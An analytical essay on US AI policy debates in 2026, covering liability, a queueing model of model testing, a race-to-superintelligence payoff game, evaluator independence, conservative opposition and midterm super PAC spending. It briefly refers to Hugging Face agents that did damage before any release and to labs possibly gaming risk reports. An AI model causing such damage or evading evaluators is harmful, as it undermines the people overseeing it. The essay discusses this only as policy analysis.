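Europe will soon test part of Sacks's idea. From 9 December 2026, the European Union will treat software as a product under strict liability. A victim will have to prove that the software was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. Constantin presents this as the choice Sacks recommends. But the EU has also kept its AI law, so it is not relying on liability alone. Its liability rules also compensate only individuals, so a company in Hugging Face's position would gain nothing.

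Sacks objects that an approval process would replace product liability. Amodei wants both regulation and liability, which answers this objection as long as Congress keeps the two separate. Sacks may face more resistance to liability from his own side, since fear of it was one reason Andreessen Horowitz opposed California's safety bill in 2024.

### Would testing become a queue?

In August 2026 Sacks argued against an earlier plan for a self-regulatory body, which he said Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind were behind. He called it "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences and are known for long queues. He expected a backlog of models waiting to be tested while China moved ahead, and noted that agencies can take years to approve drugs and aircraft.

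Whether a queue forms depends mostly on how much spare capacity the testers have. In the simplest model of a queue, where new cases arrive at random and take a random time to handle, the average time from arrival to completion is

T = 1 / (μ − λ).

Here μ is the number of models the testers can handle each month and λ is the number that arrive. If they can handle five and two arrive, a model takes ten days on average. If four arrive, it takes a month, and if 4.8 arrive, it takes five months. A small rise in the number of models can therefore cause a very long delay, even though the testers could in theory keep up.

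Sacks is right to worry about a rule that covers too many models. Google alone released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). If every version from every large developer needed a full test, five tests a month would fall far short. Amodei's November plan would add to the load, because it also requires risk assessments when a company starts training a new frontier model or using one internally. He has good reason to require them, since the Hugging Face agents did their damage before any release.

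Money and deadlines can shorten a queue. Since 1992 American drug companies have paid fees that let the drug regulator hire more reviewers, who work to target dates. Typical review times fell from about two years to about one by the end of the 1990s. Licensed private testers, which Amodei would allow, could also add capacity, but they could become too friendly with the companies they test. The aviation regulator let Boeing's own employees do much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX, and two of the aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

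### Can one company slow down alone?

Amodei says commercial pressure makes it hard for one lab to slow down unless the others do too. OpenAI paused some of its training after the July attack, but Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the labs as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does what is best for itself and all end up worse off.

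A made-up example shows how this can happen. Two equal companies, A and B, are each trying to build the first superintelligence, which is worth 100 to whoever builds it. Each can race or slow down. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one races, it has an 80 per cent chance. The risk of a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing is 5 per cent if both slow down, 20 per cent if one races and 30 per cent if both race. Each company's payoff is its chance of coming first, times 100, times the chance of avoiding a catastrophe.

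| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | A gets 47.5, B gets 47.5 | A gets 16, B gets 64 |
| A races | A gets 64, B gets 16 | A gets 35, B gets 35 |

A does better by racing whatever B does. It gets 64 instead of 47.5 if B slows down, and 35 instead of 16 if B races. The same is true for B, so both race and each gets 35. They would each have got 47.5 if both had slowed down.

The result depends on the numbers. Suppose racing is more dangerous, with a 45 per cent risk of catastrophe if one company races and 60 per cent if both do. A company that races alone now gets 44, less than the 47.5 it gets if both slow down, so it would rather slow down if it could be sure the other would too. But if its rival races, it gets 20 by racing and only 11 by slowing down. The higher risk removes the incentive to cheat, but each company still needs a reason to trust the other.

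The temptation also goes away if racing barely improves a company's chance of coming first. At the original risks, if racing alone raised that chance only from 50 to 55 per cent, the company would get 44, and would do better to slow down with its rival.

#### Could two companies simply agree?

Sacks's answer to the dilemma is that two companies can talk to each other. The table describes a single choice, but real companies meet again with every new generation of models. Each could promise to slow down for as long as the other does, and to race for ever after a single breach. If the table gives the payoffs for one generation, cheating earns 64 once and 35 in every generation after that. Let δ be the value a company puts on the next generation's payoff, as a fraction of this one's. Keeping the agreement is better when

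47.5 ≥ 64(1 − δ) + 35δ,

which is true if δ is at least 0.57. (The figure would be somewhat lower if the sum allowed for a catastrophe ending the game early.) A company that cares reasonably about its future should keep its word.

This argument works well for ordinary competition, where cartels do sometimes last for years, but it works badly near the end of a race. If a company believes that its next model could automate AI research and decide the race, it has little reason to care about future competition, and δ falls towards zero. The agreement would then be weakest just when it was most needed.

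Each company would also need to be able to tell whether the other was cheating. The New Indian Express compares this problem to the 1963 nuclear test ban, which left out underground tests because nobody could detect them reliably from a distance. From outside, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same as one where an AI is answering users' questions. This is the strongest reason for Amodei's embedded evaluators, who could observe the work from inside.

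Under the Sherman Act of 1890, competitors who agree simply to limit output break the law whatever their reasons, and Holland & Knight warn that a court could see a pacing agreement that way. Companies would face less legal risk if they shared safety research and each set its own timetable. That makes Sacks's advice rather odd, because he told the two companies both that the easiest way to avoid superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it" and that they needed no antitrust waiver. Either company could legally stop on its own, but an agreement between them to stop could be illegal.

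Daniel Hanley and Arnav Rao think the companies are exploiting the problem, and they call the request for an exemption "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026). A broad exemption would be risky, since companies that meet to discuss safety could also discuss prices. But a narrow one could allow talks about particular limits on training, with officials present and a public record afterwards.

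OpenAI and Anthropic may not be a duopoly. Sacks treats them as the whole frontier, and Alberto also thought in September that other companies would struggle to catch up. But Google says that Gemini 4 Neon, which it released on 18 November, ranks first on an index of coding agents. An agreement between two companies does little good if a third can overtake them while they wait.

#### What the companies have done

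OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down in 2026 without a government order. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, and temporarily stopped work on its next Astra model. Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model from November to January and moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security, with more than 100 to follow. It says no incident prompted the delay.

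Sacks can fairly cite these pauses as support for his view, but they were short. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. In the table's terms, a company that waits six weeks may lose only a little of its chance of coming first, so we can infer little from the delay about whether it would wait a year. Both companies also kept selling new models. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 earlier in November, according to the Bulgarian site Actualno, before it paused further general releases of frontier models.

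Anthropic's policy is the best evidence that unilateral promises are fragile. For more than two years, the company had pledged to pause development if it couldn't make a model adequately safe. In February 2026 it removed that pledge, Semafor reported, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The payoff table predicts this. Because Anthropic broke its promise under competition, it is also in a poor position to ask for trust, although it can reasonably say that this is why it wants a law.

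Competition with China has the same structure, but is harder to manage because no court has power over both sides. The New Indian Express describes a model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute in which two unequal players decide whether to race. In one version, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to catch up. The laggard stops sprinting if it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, but not if it has fewer chips. If the model is right, export controls will help less than Amodei hopes, and he should put more effort into sharing evidence of danger with Beijing. In the same model, a larger prize leaves less room for agreement, so Trump's talk of winning everything makes matters worse.

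### Who would check the labs?

Amodei's plan depends on embedded evaluators, and critics on both the left and the right doubt that they would be independent. Amodei compares the evaluators to the officials whom regulators place inside large banks. Karpf points out that the law requires banks to accept those officials and enforces this with fines. He expects evaluators to earn much less than the people they work beside and eventually to apply for jobs at Anthropic. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at its client Enron.

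The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* raises similar doubts about METR, the non-profit that Amodei named as a possible evaluator. METR takes no money from AI companies, but the magazine says some of METR's funding came from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister Daniela. Anthropic has also hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, for $1 billion over five years. Family connections don't show that METR's reports are wrong, and its report on the Hugging Face attack was unflattering to the industry. The Accenture contract is more troubling, because $200 million a year gives the firm an obvious reason not to upset Anthropic.

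Thezvi, who wants much stricter rules than Anthropic does, reports that the labs have given evaluators some access but not the full access an employee has, partly to protect trade secrets. He also doubts that a law requiring risk reports would achieve much against a company determined to game them.

Karpf would give the job to the state, and cites Lina Khan, who ran the Federal Trade Commission under Biden and says that it could already do far more to hold AI companies liable for harm. The start-up founder Brivael Le Pogam worries instead about the state, and complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never discusses aligning the officials who would control it. The government's treatment of Anthropic in 2026 gives this worry some basis, because the administration that blacklisted the company over a contract, for reasons one judge found partly punitive, would also have appointed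 the officials who decide which models are safe. A law could reduce that danger by requiring officials to publish the tests in advance, give written reasons for blocking a model and let the developer appeal quickly to a court.

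## Who opposes the Tech Right among conservatives and voters?

The Tech Right's main conservative opponents are populists and religious traditionalists. The best known are Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri, Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida and Steve Bannon, a former White House strategist who hosts the podcast *War Room*. Voters have become hostile too. In November 2026 they voted against data centres in almost every local ballot measure about them, and the Tech Right's main AI campaign group lost its most important Senate race.

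The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* divides the right into three camps. The sceptics come mostly from the religious and populist wings. The techno-optimists, such as Sacks and Andreessen, are the smallest camp but have the most money and the best access to government. The third camp consists of most elected Republicans, who like business and growth, know little about AI, and usually side with the optimists. When voters get angry, these politicians offer minor concessions, such as asking data centres to pay more for electricity.

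### What do they object to?

The most practical objection is about jobs. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a congresswoman from Georgia, warned in 2025 that AI would cause mass unemployment among working-class Americans. Many populists compare AI to the free trade that closed factories from the 1980s onwards. Trade may have made the country richer overall, but a laid-off worker in Ohio didn't necessarily share the gains. This is a fair reply to Andreessen, who explains how AI would create wealth but says much less about who would get it. But the sceptics are vague about remedies, partly because the obvious ones, such as higher taxes and benefits, are unpopular with Republicans.

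They make clearer proposals when their objections concern children. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, supports experiments with AI but not "beta testing on our children", according to a syndicated article on Mint's website. Parents worry about chatbots that manipulate teenagers or draw them into erotic conversations. In October 2025 Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to stop companies offering AI companions to minors, which a politician could support without having any opinion about superintelligence.

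Bannon's chief complaint is that AI will produce "techno-feudalism", in which a few companies rule and ordinary Americans become "digital serfs". In Blaze Media's *Silicon Rebellion* (2026), he says the basic question is whether the "tech bros" or the American people run the country. The article, written by someone who builds AI writing tools, points out that Andreessen and Thiel also consider themselves opponents of Big Tech. Andreessen's fear of "an OPEC of AI" is close to Bannon's, but Andreessen's answer is more start-ups, and a start-up that won the AI race would be just as powerful as the companies it replaced.

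#### Human dignity

Hawley's deepest objection is moral. He told a conservative conference in 2025 that "Americanism and the transhumanist revolution cannot coexist." Transhumanism is the belief that people should use technology to go beyond the natural limits of their bodies and minds. His objection applies more to Verdon, who has no particular loyalty to biological life, than to Andreessen, who promises that people will stay in control.

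Ehrett makes a similar objection in the New Atlantis, a journal about technology and ethics. He thinks the Tech Right and social conservatives have incompatible ideas of what a person is, and that the push for fast AI has made the conflict impossible to ignore. He traces the Tech Right's idea to an old Western urge to test every limit. Many religious conservatives see limits as part of being human. Christians also generally believe that people have dignity because God made them, regardless of their intelligence. On that view, a machine that could outthink everyone would matter less than a newborn baby, and a society that thought otherwise would have gone wrong even if the machine never hurt anyone. The Pope's recent encyclical on technology, *Magnifica humanitas*, was popular with conservatives who think this way.

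Better safety testing can't resolve this objection. Amodei worries that a superintelligence might not do what its makers intend, but someone who thinks it wrong to build a superior being would object even to one that obeyed perfectly. It is hard to say what else this principle rules out. Insulin and spectacles also overcome natural limits, and religious conservatives accept both. They could reply that medicine restores health while transhumanism tries to improve on it. That distinction works for many cases, but a drug that slowed ageing would be hard to classify.

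Bannon is closer to Yudkowsky than to most of Trump's advisers on whether to ban superintelligence. He told Blaze Media that "we are summoning the demon", the phrase Musk used about AI in 2014. In October 2025 he also signed a Future of Life Institute statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed it was safe and the public strongly supported it.

### How did the alliance break?

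The first open quarrel came in December 2024, before Trump took office, when he chose Sriram Krishnan as an AI adviser and right-wing activists attacked Krishnan for wanting more skilled immigration. The argument soon turned to the H-1B, a visa that lets companies hire skilled foreign workers. Musk said America needed the engineers, while Bannon said companies used the visa to replace Americans with cheaper staff. Trump sided with Musk at the time, but in September 2025 he imposed a $100,000 fee on new applications. The populists later made much the same complaint about AI, that technology companies wanted to replace American workers with something cheaper.

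In 2025 the Tech Right and its conservative opponents fought over attempts to override state AI laws. DeSantis objected that taking away states' power to regulate would let large technology companies run rampant. Many conservatives were already suspicious of the industry after years of arguments with social media companies. "The trust reservoir is depleted," said Wes Hodges of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. The America First Policy Institute, which has close ties to Trump's team, put $10 million into developing policies to help workers affected by AI, in an attempt to ease the split.

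Katherine Boyle, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, argued for keeping the alliance in a February 2025 speech. She said technology could help families by making it easier to work from home, lowering the cost of education and spreading wholesome material online. Many parents would welcome all of this. But none of it requires superintelligence or a federal law that overrides state rules on chatbots, so a Republican could agree with Boyle on every point and still vote with Hawley on AI.

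Ehrett thinks the alliance was over within a year and that social conservatives got very little from it. He complains that abortion pills have become easier to get and online gambling has spread. Not all of this is the Tech Right's fault, since online gambling was growing quickly well before 2025. His claim that the collapse was inevitable is also too strong. Political parties often contain groups that disagree about fundamental questions, and in 2026 the Tech Right's donors and most religious conservatives still supported the same party, although they seem to have stopped cooperating on AI.

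### What do Republican voters think?

Republican voters are much more cautious about AI than the Tech Right. In June 2025 the Pew Research Center asked 5,023 American adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel more excited, more concerned, or both equally. About half of Republicans were more concerned and only about 10 per cent were more excited, according to Blaze Media's *The divisive issue that could decide the midterms*. The figures for Democrats were almost the same.

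Pew asked how people feel about AI, and a person can be nervous about it without wanting new laws. In April and May 2025, Gallup more usefully asked roughly 3,100 adults to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, and developing AI as quickly as possible, even if that meant fewer rules. Among Republicans, 79 per cent chose the rules, compared with 88 per cent of Democrats. Gallup ran the survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that wants America to beat China in AI and so had little reason to exaggerate support for going slowly.

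In a Future of Life Institute survey of 2,000 adults in the autumn of 2025, 64 per cent thought that superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it was proven safe and controllable. The institute campaigns for this policy, and its figure covers all adults, so it is weaker evidence about Republicans than Gallup's.

These polls don't show how much Republicans care about safety rules. Someone can prefer those rules and still choose a candidate based on immigration. The 2026 elections were a better test of how much the issue matters to them.

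### Who paid for the AI campaigns?

Two super PAC networks, the Tech Right's Leading the Future and the Anthropic-backed Public First, fought over AI regulation in 2026. Each backed candidates from both parties.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main donors | Andreessen, Horowitz, and Greg and Anna Brockman | Anthropic, some of its staff, and donors whose names are not public |
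| Arm for Democrats | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy |
| Arm for Republicans | American Mission | Defending Our Values |
| Total spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

The spending totals and results come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, published the week of the election. The safety side outspent the industry, contrary to the usual picture, though Andreessen and Horowitz had plenty of money left. The two men gave $116 million to political causes over the whole election cycle, mostly to help Republicans, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler's *Dems made Big Tech a foil*.

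Public First's funding is less transparent than its policies on AI companies might suggest. Anthropic announced its two gifts of $20 million, and Amodei personally gave $1 million to one of the network's super PACs, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026). But much of the money passes through Public First Action, a non-profit that doesn't have to name its donors. Similarly, Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, and a watchdog complained that this broke disclosure rules. The super PACs deny wrongdoing.

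Neither side said much about AI in its advertisements. Leading the Future copied this approach from the cryptocurrency industry, which in 2024 ran advertisements about whatever voters already cared about, according to Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). A Leading the Future advertisement in Texas called the Republican Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior" and mentioned technology only as a way to "defeat China", The Texas Tribune (2026) reported. A Public First advertisement praised a Democrat in Oregon for standing up to drug companies. So even when the candidates won, their victories gave almost no evidence of what voters thought of AI.

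### What did the money achieve?

In the primaries, both networks mostly backed winners. By the summer, Leading the Future had supported 28 candidates; 25 had won, one had lost and two had yet to face voters, according to an article republished by Rep. Lieu's office. Many of the winners would probably have won anyway. Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* describes the group backing Trump-endorsed Senate frontrunners in Louisiana and Oklahoma. Its money may have mattered more to less prominent candidates. Al Olszewski told the Los Angeles Times he "got crushed" in a Republican primary in Montana, which he lost by 30 points after the network spent $877,000 on advertisements for his opponent.

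The most expensive fight was the June Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI safety law, was the safety side's ideal candidate. He lost to Micah Lasher even though Public First spent $15 million to help him and Leading the Future spent $8 million against him. Attacks may have been more effective than praise.

The victory hurt Leading the Future. It alarmed people who wanted AI regulation, and they organised. OpenAI employees objected to Brockman's part in it, and he dropped plans to give the group another $25 million. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that he told staff the subject had become "so much of a distraction". In October the investor Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the group had named, said he wouldn't give again.

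Leading the Future then became cautious. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) found that only 5 per cent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Most of the 41 winners on Leading the Future's list were in safe seats, so the total overstates the group's success.

The network did badly when it took risks. It backed Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". The network's House candidates Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina also lost.

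Public First, which is funded by Anthropic, did well with the Democrats it backed and badly with the Republicans. Its winning candidates included Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who had each written a major state AI law. Four Republicans it backed in House races lost, including Scott Singer in Florida. Jared Moskowitz, the Democrat who beat Singer, had received more than $300,000 of help in his primary from Leading the Future, which is funded by the Tech Right.

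Leading the Future may not get what it wanted from the candidates it helped, either. It spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now governor-elect of Florida, who then backed state AI regulations that its funders oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its largest beneficiaries, wants federal guardrails. But the group doesn't need its candidates to agree with it on everything. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so blocking a new law takes far fewer allies than passing one.

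### Are the spending figures right?

Totals for the AI groups' spending vary widely. Gage, whose guide for the Higher Ground Institute is the most detailed account of their results, counts $72.3 million up to 6 November. Of this, $27.9 million came from the Tech Right's network and $44.4 million from Public First and other critics of the industry. NDTV Profit's figures for the two main networks add up to $117 million.

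Most of the gap probably comes from what each source counts. Gage uses independent expenditures reported to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which are mainly advertisements for or against particular federal candidates. These figures exclude spending on state elections, such as the advertisements for Donalds, and running costs such as staff. They are better for comparing particular races, while the larger totals better show how much each side put into the campaign.

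Leading the Future said it had raised more than $125 million in 2025, but the main committee's report to the FEC (2026) shows $50.3 million. The public figure may include pledges and money given to related groups. Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028* reports that the main committee had taken in $76 million and paid out $52.2 million by 14 October 2026. The committee passed $47 million of that to other committees, so adding its payments to theirs would count the same money twice. It had $23.8 million left, which supports Gage's statement that the network finished with more than $20 million unspent. These figures stop before the final weeks of the campaign, which the reports due on 3 December cover.

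Spending on Graham is the hardest figure to establish. Gage gives $3.2 million based on the federal record, while news reports give $4.1 million or $4.8 million. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) listed $2.5 million on 1 December, but only for one committee, Building the Future. Miller and colleagues say the money came through two arms of the network, which may explain part of the difference.

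Gage's results mostly agree with the news reports, but two of her claims need correcting. She writes that two left-leaning groups, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, went "11 for 11" against their targets. Both groups' lists include the Ohio senator Jon Husted, so they had only ten different targets. She also says Leading the Future entered three competitive general-election races and lost them all. NDTV Profit lists a fourth, the close Senate race in Mississippi, where Leading the Future backed Cindy Hyde-Smith and the result was not yet known.

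#### Which side is Alliance for a Better Future on?

Gage describes Alliance for a Better Future as a pro-AI group allied with the Tech Right. The American Conservative calls the group socially conservative and quotes its adviser Brad Littlejohn, who compares unrestrained AI development to a runaway train. Littlejohn says AI is already doing "clear harms" to children, workers and communities.

Littlejohn's account of Alliance for a Better Future is the better evidence, because he works with the group and was speaking about its subject. Gage's case seems to rest on the group spending about $2 million to help three Republican Senate candidates, Susan Collins, Mike Rogers and Ashley Hinson, but a socially conservative group could easily have supported them too. The group therefore probably belongs with the sceptics. If so, the defeat of its three candidates was not a defeat for the Tech Right,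 and Gage is also wrong that the populist right had no election money of its own.

### Did voters punish the Tech Right?

The Democrats won so many races in 2026 that it is hard to tell how much AI affected any of them. On 3 December a recount gave them their 260th House seat, according to The National Memo's *Busted! In Midterm Aftermath, Trump's MAGA SuperPAC Is Almost Broke*. That is 45 more than they won in 2024, and they also gained nine Senate seats.

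PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* (2026) calculates the share of each group's general-election spending that supported a winner or opposed a loser. The share was 3 per cent of $345 million for the main Republican Senate group, 100 per cent of $282 million for its Democratic counterpart, and 1 per cent of $87 million for Musk's America PAC. The gap between the parties' groups reflects a very good year for Democrats more than the skill of their strategists.

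The left-leaning AI groups' perfect record, which included the defeats of nine Republicans, is also weak evidence that their advertisements worked, and Leading the Future's three defeats are weak evidence that its support hurt its candidates. If any Republican in a close race had a 90 per cent chance of losing in 2026, whatever AI groups spent, and the results were independent, three such candidates would all lose 73 per cent of the time and nine would all lose 39 per cent of the time. A national swing makes it even more likely that they all lose, because it moves every race in the same direction.

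In NBC's exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, and two-thirds said AI would do society more harm than good. But voters can call several issues major, and many who disliked AI may have planned to vote Democratic anyway. According to the conservative commentator Erickson, in *Incoming Official Admits a Crime*, Trump and Vance mainly blame the Iran war for the defeat. They have an obvious reason not to blame their own AI policy, but a war is a good explanation for a large swing.

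Some Republicans blame the party's message on AI for its election results. Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist for technology companies who had no obvious reason to flatter the industry's critics, told Miller and colleagues that "'beat China' did not resonate at all" in places where the party needed it to. But the election was also bad for conservative sceptics. Most of the new members who want to regulate AI are Democrats, and the safety network mostly failed to elect more Republicans who agreed with it.

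### The votes on data centres

The local votes on data centres are better evidence of what people want, because voters were asked directly about data centres and the choices had no party labels. Gage counts 41 local measures in ten states, almost half of them in Ohio, and the industry lost all but one, in Harwood, North Dakota. NDTV Profit reports that 43 cities voted for restrictions, which can't be a count of the same 41 measures, but on either count the industry lost almost everywhere.

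These votes took place where residents were already worried enough to put the question on the ballot, so national opposition is probably weaker than the results suggest. People may also object to a data centre's noise or its effect on their electricity bills without objecting to AI. Bannon warns that data centres are draining the country's aquifers, but Blaze Media puts their share of national freshwater consumption at about 0.2 per cent. A single large site could still strain a dry town's water supply.

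Populist conservatives and left-wing critics of AI were on the same side in these votes. Their wins had a more concrete effect than winning a seat in Congress, because a town that refuses a data centre immediately delays that project. The company can usually build somewhere else, but as more towns refuse, it will have fewer sites to choose from and face longer delays.
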